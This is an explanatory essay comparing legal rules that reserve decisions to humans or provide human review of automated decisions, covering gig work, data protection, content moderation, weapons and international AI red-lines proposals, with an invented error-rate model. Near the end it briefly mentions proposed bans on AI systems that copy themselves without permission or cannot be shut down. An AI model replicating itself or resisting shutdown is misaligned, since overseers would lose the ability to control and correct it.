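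The division between the two articles makes sense given how many decisions each covers. Suppose a platform allocates 200,000 orders and suspends 100 couriers a day, and a proper decision takes ten minutes. Deciding the suspensions would take people about 17 hours a day. Deciding the orders would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 4,400 full-time staff, to prevent mistakes that mostly cost a courier a few euros. Cases in between are more difficult. If software offers one courier fewer and fewer orders, no single allocation matters much, but together they may be as detrimental as a suspension. Article 10(5) would then require a human decision, even though nobody at the platform had realised one was needed.

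### Few countries met the deadline

A directive, unlike a regulation, normally gives people no rights against a private company until their country has put it into national law. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for doing so. Only four member states met it, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian report on the same count. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have adopted parts of the directive.

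Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act quickly (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). The Commission can also take them to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

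Until Germany acts, a courier in Berlin whose account the platform suspends will probably have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which offers real protection if no human took part in the decision. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber under that article in August, its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, so some drivers waited eight years for the ruling.

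Members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted a weaker requirement on 12 June 2026 in Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work. Under Article 15 of the ILO's *Convention concernant le travail décent dans l'économie des plateformes* (2026), platforms must offer a review of automated decisions to withhold pay, suspend or deactivate an account, or end the work, but only on request. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) describes this as review "with appropriate human involvement". The treaty sets no number of days for the review and lets states exclude limited categories of platforms and workers. It will enter into force a year after two states have ratified it and will bind only states that ratify.

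Employees outside the platform economy can rely on neither text. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a post on a labour law blog, cites an OECD survey that found algorithmic management to be common in ordinary firms. On average across the European countries covered, 79 per cent of managers said their firm used at least one such tool. The post argues that the treaty's explanation and review could serve as a benchmark for these workplaces too. The argument is persuasive for a warehouse worker whose shifts depend on a score, though such a worker may already have a works council and protection against dismissal, so the rules might add less than they would for platform workers.

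### From prior decision to review: the United Kingdom and Brazil

The UK has moved most automated decisions from human decision before the act to human review after it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied fully since 5 February 2026. An organisation no longer needs an exception to make a solely automated decision with significant effects, if it informs people about such decisions and lets them make their case, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The lawyer Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

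The prohibition still applies mainly to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. It has exceptions for explicit consent and for some decisions that the law authorises or a contract makes necessary. While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it removed the right to meaningful human involvement in all other decisions.

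For many loans the change is modest, because a bank that could rely on the contract exception already had to offer a review on request. It matters more for an employer with 40 applicants for a job, which could hardly have claimed that it needed software to reject them. The employer no longer has to justify the automation, and rejected applicants have to ask if they want a person to review the decision. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could change which decisions the rules cover without a new act.

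The same section contains an arrangement that fits neither form. Police forces do not have to inform people or offer them a review if doing so would, for example, prejudice an investigation. Instead, they must reconsider the decision themselves, without waiting for a request, as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. The standard for the intelligence services is far lower. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision falls outside the definition even if nobody uses that opportunity.

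Brazil went further and dropped the requirement that a human carry out the review. Article 20 of its data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to have a "natural person" review solely automated decisions that affected their interests. A provisional measure removed those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unviable, especially those of start-ups, and harm the supply of credit. The veto stood, so Brazilians still have the right to a review, but a bank, for example, may let software carry it out.

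An automated review can sometimes help. If a customer was refused because of someone else's debt, the customer can correct the record and the software may reach a different result. But if the data are right and the model is wrong about the customer, running it again will repeat the mistake.

### Online platforms and the right to an explanation

Content moderation is perhaps the largest field in which the law relies on review. Article 20 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts and suspend accounts automatically, but they must then give users at least six months to complain electronically and free of charge. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Software can still do most of the work, so this falls short of a right to have a person decide. Small companies are generally exempt.

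People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, but few review procedures allow challenges to errors in both directions. Bank customers, for example, do not appeal against loans they should not have received, so review seldom corrects an error that favours the person concerned.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but not to have it reconsidered. They can ask what role an AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The 2026 amendment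 postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so people probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027.

| Rule | Decisions covered | When a human must act | Who has to start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract | Before | The platform |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Significant decisions that software took or supported | After, with a reply within two weeks | The worker |
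| ILO Convention No. 193, Article 15 | Non-payment, suspension, deactivation, termination | After | The worker |
| UK, Article 22B | Significant decisions using sensitive data | Before, with exceptions | The organisation |
| UK, Article 22C | Other significant decisions | After | The person affected |
| UK police, section 50C(3) | Decisions exempt from the usual safeguards | After | The police |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions affecting a person's interests | Never | The person affected, who may get an automated review |
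| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Removing or keeping content, suspending accounts | After | The user, or whoever reported the content |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output | Never | The person affected, who gets an explanation |

### An invented example

A human check on every case may prevent more errors than a review of the few cases that people contest, depending on how well the humans check. To take an invented example, suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 5 per cent of them wrongly go against the person concerned.

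Under human review after the act, 10 per cent of the 5,000 wronged people contest the decision and 60 per cent of those succeed, which corrects 300 errors and leaves 4,700. Under a human decision before the act, people check all 100,000 cases and catch 30 per cent of the errors, which leaves 3,500. They also wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the 95,000 correct outcomes, which adds 950 errors and brings the total to 4,450.

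In general, let N be the number of decisions and e the share that are wrong. Let c be the share of wronged people who contest and s the share of those who succeed. Let d be the share of errors that a prior check catches, and r the share of correct outcomes that it wrongly reverses. Then:

- errors left under human review = N × e × (1 − c × s)
- errors left under a prior human decision = N × [e × (1 − d) + r × (1 − e)]

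The two are equal when c × s = d − r × (1 − e) ÷ e, which with these figures is 0.30 − 0.19 = 0.11. Review therefore leaves fewer errors if it corrects more than 11 per cent of them. This would happen, for example, if 19 per cent of wronged people contested the decision and 60 per cent of those succeeded.

| | Human review | Prior human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a person handles | 500 | 100,000 |
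| Errors corrected | 300 | 1,500 |
| New errors | 0 | 950 |
| Errors left | 4,700 | 4,450 |
| Hours of work, at ten minutes a case | 83 | 16,667 |

The prior check avoids 250 more errors than review but needs about 16,600 more hours, or 66 hours for each extra error avoided. The comparison slightly understates the time review takes, because some people whom the software treated correctly will also contest the decision. If 2 per cent of them did so, there would be 1,900 more cases and review would take 400 hours, still a small fraction of the time the prior check needs.

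The result is very sensitive to r, the rate at which checkers reverse correct decisions. If they wrongly reverse 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, 5,400 errors remain, more than the software would have made alone. If only 2 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong, checkers who wrongly reverse 1 per cent raise the number of errors from 2,000 to 2,380. A prior check by people of fixed ability thus becomes harder to justify as software improves, unless they learn to reverse only clear mistakes.

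### Appeals in practice

American health insurance provides some of the best data. Many people, most of them over 65, receive their public health cover through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that these insurers denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly, so the insurers themselves reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9.3 per cent of the total.

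This figure cannot go straight into the model, because 9.3 per cent is a share of all denials and the model uses the share of wrong denials that were corrected. Nobody knows how many denials were wrong. If one in five were, or 820,000, appeals corrected 46 per cent of the errors. If three in five were, appeals corrected about 15 per cent. A second check of every denial might have caught 30 per cent of the wrong ones and reversed 1 per cent of the right ones. In that case, appeals would have left fewer errors than the check if less than about a third of the denials were wrong, and more errors otherwise.

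People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which suggests that fewer than 80 per cent of all denials were wrong. KFF also points out that a successful appeal may only mean that the first request lacked a document. But appeal rates varied from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS, and patients' cases are unlikely to have differed that much. In traditional, government-run Medicare, appeals reversed under 2 per cent of the denials in 2022.

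Federal rules require a doctor or another suitable health professional to review a request before a Medicare Advantage plan denies it as not medically necessary. A person had therefore already reviewed, at least formally, many of the denials that insurers later reversed.

Early in the pandemic, YouTube had fewer reviewers at work and let software remove more videos without them. Removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25 to 49 per cent, so the software was evidently making more mistakes. Yet the share of removals that uploaders appealed against hardly changed, rising from 2.7 to 2.9 per cent. Spammers rarely appeal, which keeps that share low, and the figures predate the Digital Services Act, but they still suggest that a low rate of complaints is not a reliable sign of good decisions.

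A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, by contrast supports checking first. Nearly a third of the workers said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those had later been cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts, and they may not know whether a human took part in the decision. But if close to half of all deactivations are wrong, even a mediocre check beforehand prevents many errors with little effort. In the model, when half of the decisions are wrong, review afterward would have to correct 29 per cent of the errors to match a prior check that catches 30 per cent.

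### When review cannot replace a prior decision

An error count gives the same weight to a mistake that lasts a day and one that is permanent. Review after the act cannot correct an irreversible mistake. The family of someone killed by a weapon can win compensation, but this does not undo the death. A decision can also become irreversible while the person waits for review. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects a tenant, the flat may have gone to somebody else by the time a human reads the complaint.

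Some people never learn that there was a decision. Job applicants rejected by software may assume that a recruiter preferred someone else, and people whom software kept from seeing a vacancy do not know that the job existed. In the example, if only half of the wronged people find out, the contest rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent and 4,850 errors remain. Duties to inform people, such as those in the UK's new rules and the Platform Work Directive, can fix part of this. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to give users reasons when they make a post less visible. But an institution cannot notify people it has not identified, or suspects in a secret investigation. For those suspects, the British rule that police must reconsider the decision unprompted works better than a right to ask for reconsideration.

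People can also be harmed while they wait for a review. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a preliminary legal analysis of the ILO treaty, points out that losing an account can immediately cut off a worker's income and the ratings they built up over years. A courier who earns €80 a day, six days a week, would lose €960 in earnings during a review that took the full two weeks allowed by the directive, even if the courier won. KFF similarly notes that patients' health may suffer while an appeal is pending.

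Legislators can reduce this harm by delaying the act so that the person affected has time to seek review first. Under the EU regulation on business users of online platforms, a platform that ends its service to a trader must usually give 30 days' notice, which leaves time to complain before the income stops. Notice works for a seller with low ratings, but not for an account that someone is using for fraud.

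The errors that remain after review also fall unevenly, because people with time, confidence and a good command of the language are more likely to contest a decision. According to the analysis of the ILO treaty, migrant and refugee workers may know little about their rights and fear retaliation, and individual claims are often too small to be worth pursuing in a distant court. A check before the act also misses some errors, but it does not rely on the victim being able to complain.

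### The case for review

Review after the act can still be the better choice for reversible decisions that people know about, mainly because it costs less. In the example, review takes 17 minutes of work for each error it corrects, while the prior check takes about 30 hours for each error it removes on balance. The customers or taxpayers whom the rule is meant to protect often pay for those hours.

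Human review after the act is also faster for nearly everyone. If a benefits office's software approves most claims correctly within seconds, requiring an official to decide each one first would make thousands of people wait for money to protect the few whose claims the software gets wrong. A rule that reserves only refusals for officials avoids this, but claimants facing refusal still have to wait.

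Reviewing contested decisions also makes better use of a reviewer's attention. Someone who checks every case sees 19 correct decisions for each wrong one and tends to stop looking. Mistakes are much more common among contested cases. If 500 wronged people and 1,900 others contest, about one case in five is wrong. The reviewer also has the person's own account of what happened, which the software lacked. When an insurer reverses a denial after receiving a missing document, it is responding to new information that a doctor rereading the original file would not have had.

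Institutions can reduce their work further by making complaints difficult. Under a prior-decision rule they may be tempted to hire a token checker, and under a review rule to make the complaint form hard to find. Hiding the form is easier for an outsider to detect, because anyone can try to file a complaint and time the answer. It is also easier to fix. If clear reasons and a one-click form doubled the contest rate in the example from 10 to 20 per cent, and the success rate stayed the same, 4,400 errors would remain. That is fewer than under the prior check, for 167 hours of work instead of 16,667, or about 800 hours if the number of unfounded complaints also doubled.

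## The criteria compared on the same cases

Rules that reserve decisions to humans differ on six points, including when a person has to act. The table compares the five main texts and four narrower rules on all six, as of early December 2026.

| Text | Decisions covered | Which human | What the human must do | When | Exceptions | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Someone able to change the result | Weigh all the relevant data | Before, or after if an exception applies | Contract, authorising law, consent | Binding; amendment pending |
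| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Listed fields of use; some products | Trained overseers | Monitor, override, stop | During use | Low-risk systems; many older ones | Binding, but applies only from December 2027 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Irreversible, or life and death | Not specified | Make the "final determination" | Before | "As a rule" | Voluntary; unchanged since 2021 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Before activation, at the latest | None for judgment; several for senior review | Internal; new edition overdue |
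| US–China statement | Use of nuclear weapons | Not specified | Keep "control" | Not specified | None | Political; not repeated in the same words |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Suspending or ending a worker's account | Not specified | Decide | Before | None | Binding on states; four met the deadline |
| Canada's directive | Federal decisions at impact Levels III and IV | An official | Make the final decision | Before | Levels I and II | Internal; in force |
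| Germany, section 35a | Administrative acts involving discretion or a margin of assessment | An official | Decide | Before | Tax and social security have their own rules | Statute; in force |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Decisions of judges, public bodies and doctors | The office-holder | Decide | Before | Support and clerical tasks | Statute; in force |

More people are trying to change Article 22 than any other provision in the table, but its prohibition will probably survive. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the EU's data protection authorities want to keep it in principle. The governments' April compromise also kept it but made the contract exception easier to use, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

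### Ten decisions and six criteria

Suppose software makes each of these decisions. A bank refuses a loan, an authority rejects an asylum claim, and a court sends someone to prison for five years. A public hospital gives its last ventilator to another patient. A ship's gun shoots down a missile, a drone kills a fighter it has identified, and a country launches a nuclear weapon. An electricity company cuts off a region of two million people to prevent a wider blackout. A central bank raises its interest rate by a quarter of a point, and a parliament passes a law.

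The next table applies each criterion by itself and ignores the limits on where its text applies, so the GDPR's test, for example, also covers soldiers. The field and office criteria depend on lists, so their columns use the lists in the AI Act and in Italy's law. "Reserved" means a person must decide beforehand. "Reviewable" means software may decide, but a person must be able to stop or override it, or reconsider its decision. "Untouched" means the criterion requires nothing.

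| Decision | Effect on a person | Field of use | Office | Discretion | Irreversibility | Lethality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Reviewable | Reviewable | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Asylum rejection | Reserved | Reviewable | Reserved | Untouched | Reserved | Untouched |
| Prison sentence | Reserved | Reviewable | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Untouched |
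| Ventilator allocation | Reserved | Reviewable | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Missile-defence intercept | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reserved | Reserved | Untouched |
| Strike on a person | Reserved | Untouched | Untouched | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Nuclear launch | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Shutting down a regional grid | Untouched | Reviewable | Untouched | Untouched | Unclear | Untouched |
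| Interest rate | Untouched | Untouched | Unclear | Reserved | Untouched | Untouched |
| Passing a law | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reserved | Untouched | Untouched |

The loan is marked "reviewable" under the GDPR's criterion, assuming the bank can rely on the contract exception or on consent. Without an exception, the refusal would be reserved to humans.

Only the ventilator case comes under all six criteria. It is unusual because the decision concerns one patient, falls to a doctor, leaves that doctor a choice and may be fatal. No decision counts as "reserved" under the field-of-use criterion, because the AI Act requires oversight of a system, not a human decision on each case.

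The GDPR's criterion is designed to protect individuals, so it applies only to decisions about an identifiable person. It therefore covers the strike that kills one fighter but not the nuclear launch that kills 100,000 people.

The asylum result comes from the wording of refugee law, which requires a state to grant refugee status to anyone who qualifies and so leaves the official no discretion. Under the German test, a law could therefore let software decide asylum claims, even though deciding whether to believe an applicant's account is among the hardest judgments in public administration.

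The irreversibility criterion covers the missile intercept because nobody can put a destroyed missile back together. Under UNESCO's wording, a person would have to decide each shot unless waiting would defeat the purpose, and here it plainly would. Whether the criterion covers the power cut depends on what the company knows. The company can restore the electricity within hours, but if it knows that some people in the region depend on breathing machines at home, it knows the cut may do irreversible harm.

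Discretion is the only criterion that clearly covers both the interest rate decision and the law. A parliament has more freedom to choose than any official. But section 35a applies only to rulings in individual cases, so the German rule itself covers neither decision. Italy's article on public bodies might cover a central bank, though its drafters probably had ordinary administration in mind.

The rows on weapons look stricter than the policy is. Directive 3000.09 allows a drone that selects human targets by itself if senior officials approve it, so the decision to strike is reserved to humans only if the Pentagon chooses to do so.

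### Where each criterion goes wrong

| Criterion | Main strength | A case it wrongly includes | A case it wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a person | Covers any industry, including new ones | A €3 change to a contract | A power cut to two million people |
| Field of use | A provider knows in advance whether it applies | A credit check for a €10 phone contract | A private health insurer's refusal of a claim |
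| Office | Easy to apply, with a named person to answer | A €35 parking charge | A platform closing a courier's account |
| Discretion | Finds the cases that rules cannot settle | A missile intercept | An asylum rejection |
| Irreversibility | Covers mistakes that no appeal can correct | Deleting a spam message for good | An interest rate that ruins a business |
| Lethality | Covers the gravest outcomes in every field | A shock from an implanted defibrillator | Deporting someone who is later killed |

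Some of these judgments are debatable. A campaigner might say the €3 change belongs under Article 22, since a company that makes it a million times earns €3 million. The German legislature might argue that courts can fully review an asylum rejection, so the applicant gets a human judgment in the end.

Most of the errors occur because the criteria don't fully reflect how much is at stake. Office and discretion depend on the legal form of a decision, not its stakes. Irreversibility doesn't depend on the stakes either, so it covers the spam message. Lethality covers only one kind of high stakes, so it excludes a life sentence.

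A combination of criteria would fit the ten cases better than any single one. A rule could reserve for humans the decisions that do severe harm if they are wrong, are hard to reverse and leave enough time for a person to think. It would usually exclude the loan, because the customer can apply elsewhere. It would also exclude the intercept and any power cut that has to happen within seconds, because they leave too little time. It would cover asylum, prison, the ventilator, the strike and the nuclear launch, although a president might have only ten minutes to decide on a launch. It would probably cover the interest rate and the law too.

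Deciding who should measure severity is difficult. Canada's questionnaire already combines severity, duration and reversibility, but the department that wants to automate a decision fills it in. A list of fields is cruder but harder to manipulate, so legislators may reasonably prefer it for binding law.

### Four reasons for wanting a human

The texts and their defenders rely mainly on four reasons: error, accountability, legality and dignity. More accurate machines would affect each of them differently.

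**Error.** A human decision leaves fewer wrong outcomes than software alone if the person considering the case corrects more mistakes than they introduce. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a facial match rests on this argument, since its recital refers to the consequences of a wrong match.

This reason would no longer hold if machines became accurate enough. Checkers who catch 30 per cent of errors and wrongly reverse 1 per cent of correct decisions add more errors than they remove when the software is wrong in fewer than about 3.2 per cent of cases. The main objection is that people are already less accurate than machines in some fields, as the simulation of bail decisions in New York suggested. But a model may be right 99 per cent of the time and still be wrong about nearly everyone from one small country, so a legislator should ask for error rates by group before dropping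 the requirement for a human.

**Accountability.** A person must make any grave decision, because somebody must answer for it and a machine cannot be punished or feel a reprimand. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council on 24 November that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

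This argument has the same weak point as the case for officials' discretion, since an institution can answer for a decision that none of its staff made. Someone must answer for even a rare mistake, but a human signature is less useful for this when the software is more accurate. An employee who defers to software that is right 999 times in 1,000 is acting sensibly and cannot fairly be blamed for the one mistake. As the software's accuracy improves, more of the responsibility belongs with whoever chose and tested it.

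**Legality.** The law gives duties to people and institutions, such as a commander's duty to weigh civilian harm or an authority's duty to give reasons. Some of these duties require assessing the particular case, and a person who leaves that to software has not done it. This is the main reason for human control in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where the draft text ties human judgment and control to compliance with international law.

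Whether this reason would still apply if machines improved depends on the duty. If the law requires a result, such as not attacking civilians, a sufficiently accurate machine could deliver it, which is roughly Türkiye's point. If the law requires a procedure, such as hearing the applicant in person, accuracy makes no difference. The strongest objection is that legislators can change the procedure, as Austria's lower house voted to do in September, so legality explains why an official must obey the present rule but not why the rule should stay.

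Under the **dignity** criterion, a person facing a serious decision is entitled to have it made by someone who understands what the outcome means for a human life. Software does not understand this, so a person must decide. The ICRC's objection to weapons that target people draws partly on this kind of argument, as did the Bavarian opposition's case against automated discretion.

Greater accuracy would not remove the concern about dignity, because a machine could reach the right sentence every time and still not understand it. But a human decision does not guarantee understanding either. The Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim gave the patient nothing more than software would have. An innocent defendant might also prefer a machine that acquits them to a judge who understands them and convicts them anyway. This objection defeats dignity as a reason for token human involvement, but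 not the claim that a prisoner should be able to put their case to a person who listens.

Dignity is therefore the only one of the four criteria that would still require a human decision, and not just a responsible institution, if machines became more accurate than people. But it doesn't cover all the cases in the texts. It applies to the sentence, the asylum claim and the strike. It doesn't apply to a missile, and it is hard to see how a bank disrespects someone by calculating their credit risk. The obvious reason for humans to decide an interest rate or a law is instead that people should govern themselves. None of the nine texts in the first table reserves a decision to humans on grounds of dignity.

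### What no text reserves

**Collective and political decisions.** Constitutions and central bank statutes assign lawmaking and monetary policy to named bodies of people, so their drafters had no need to exclude software. These laws specify who votes but not how much of the thinking the voters must do themselves. Suppose a rate-setting committee of nine adopts a model's recommendation at every meeting for three years. A quarter-point rise adds €750 a year to the interest on a variable-rate mortgage of €300,000, or €3 billion across four million such households. The WP251 test of meaningful involvement would protect a customer refused a phone contract but would not apply to the committee. The AI Act classes software as high-risk if it is intended to influence how people vote, but not if it drafts the laws their representatives pass.

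Extending the rules calls for caution, because committee members already rely on economic models, and a court that examined whether members of parliament had really thought about a bill would interfere with parliament. A milder remedy would be to publish what the model recommended and how often the committee departed from it.

**Long chains of small decisions.** Every criterion except the field of use applies to one decision at a time. Suppose a city's software ranks requests for housing repairs each Monday, and a family's complaint about damp falls just below the cut-off for 26 weeks in a row. Each ranking delays the repair by a week, which is neither irreversible nor similar to a legal effect. Together, the rankings leave the family in a damp flat for half a year. As with a courier who is offered fewer and fewer orders, someone has to notice that the small decisions amount to a single larger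 one. A rule could, for example, require a person to look at any request that the software has put off four times.

**The decision to delegate.** Binding law controls parts of the choice about which decisions go to software. Germany requires a legal provision before an authority fully automates an act, and Pentagon officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon. Only UNESCO's Recommendation, which is unenforceable, states the general principle that the choice to cede control stays with humans.

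The gap matters more when software chooses which cases go to people. Suppose a benefits system refers 300 of 2,000 daily claims to case handlers because its confidence scores for them are low. After retraining, its scores rise and it refers only 100. The other 200 claims a day no longer reach a case handler, though no person decided that they shouldn't. In France, the Constitutional Council's ban on relying solely on algorithms that revise their own rules would cover a system that retrained itself without the authority's approval. But if an engineer retrained it and an official approved the update without asking about referrals, even the French rule might not prevent the change.

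### General lists and the response of governments

Campaigners have tried to fill some of these gaps with a single international list. The best known attempt is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 prominent signatories, and the campaign now has more than 300. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

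The campaign gives examples but endorses no fixed list, and only two of the examples clearly reserve a decision to humans. One would prohibit delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI. The other would prohibit weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. Most of the others would ban a use or capability regardless of who makes the decision, such as mass surveillance or systems that copy themselves without permission. The "termination principle" would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. It reserves to humans the power to stop a system, which is closer to the AI Act's idea of oversight.

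The campaign overstates one precedent when it says the United States and China have already agreed to the principle in its nuclear example. Their statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not command and control. The campaign gives no examples about loans, asylum, sentencing or hospitals. Its criterion, universally unacceptable danger, suits a treaty between rivals but leaves out most decisions that people face.

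*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, is more general still. Its endorsers range from the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders, so the wish to keep humans in charge of AI is shared across political camps. It is easier to get such varied support for a broad principle than for a list of particular decisions.

Governments did respond, but mostly to a different question, how companies should develop and test powerful models. On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders published a joint appeal, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Three days later AI Safety Connect's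 *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the Call's organisers helped to write, put the number of heads of state and government at more than 27. It welcomed the appeal and asked for negotiations on international thresholds. Meeting all of these demands would not stop a government from letting software reject asylum claims.

The United States took the opposite position. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026). Weapons were the area where a list was closest to becoming law, but Russia refused in November to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

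No international agreement on red lines was in place by early December, less than a month before the Call's deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they meet that schedule, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the Call's deadline.
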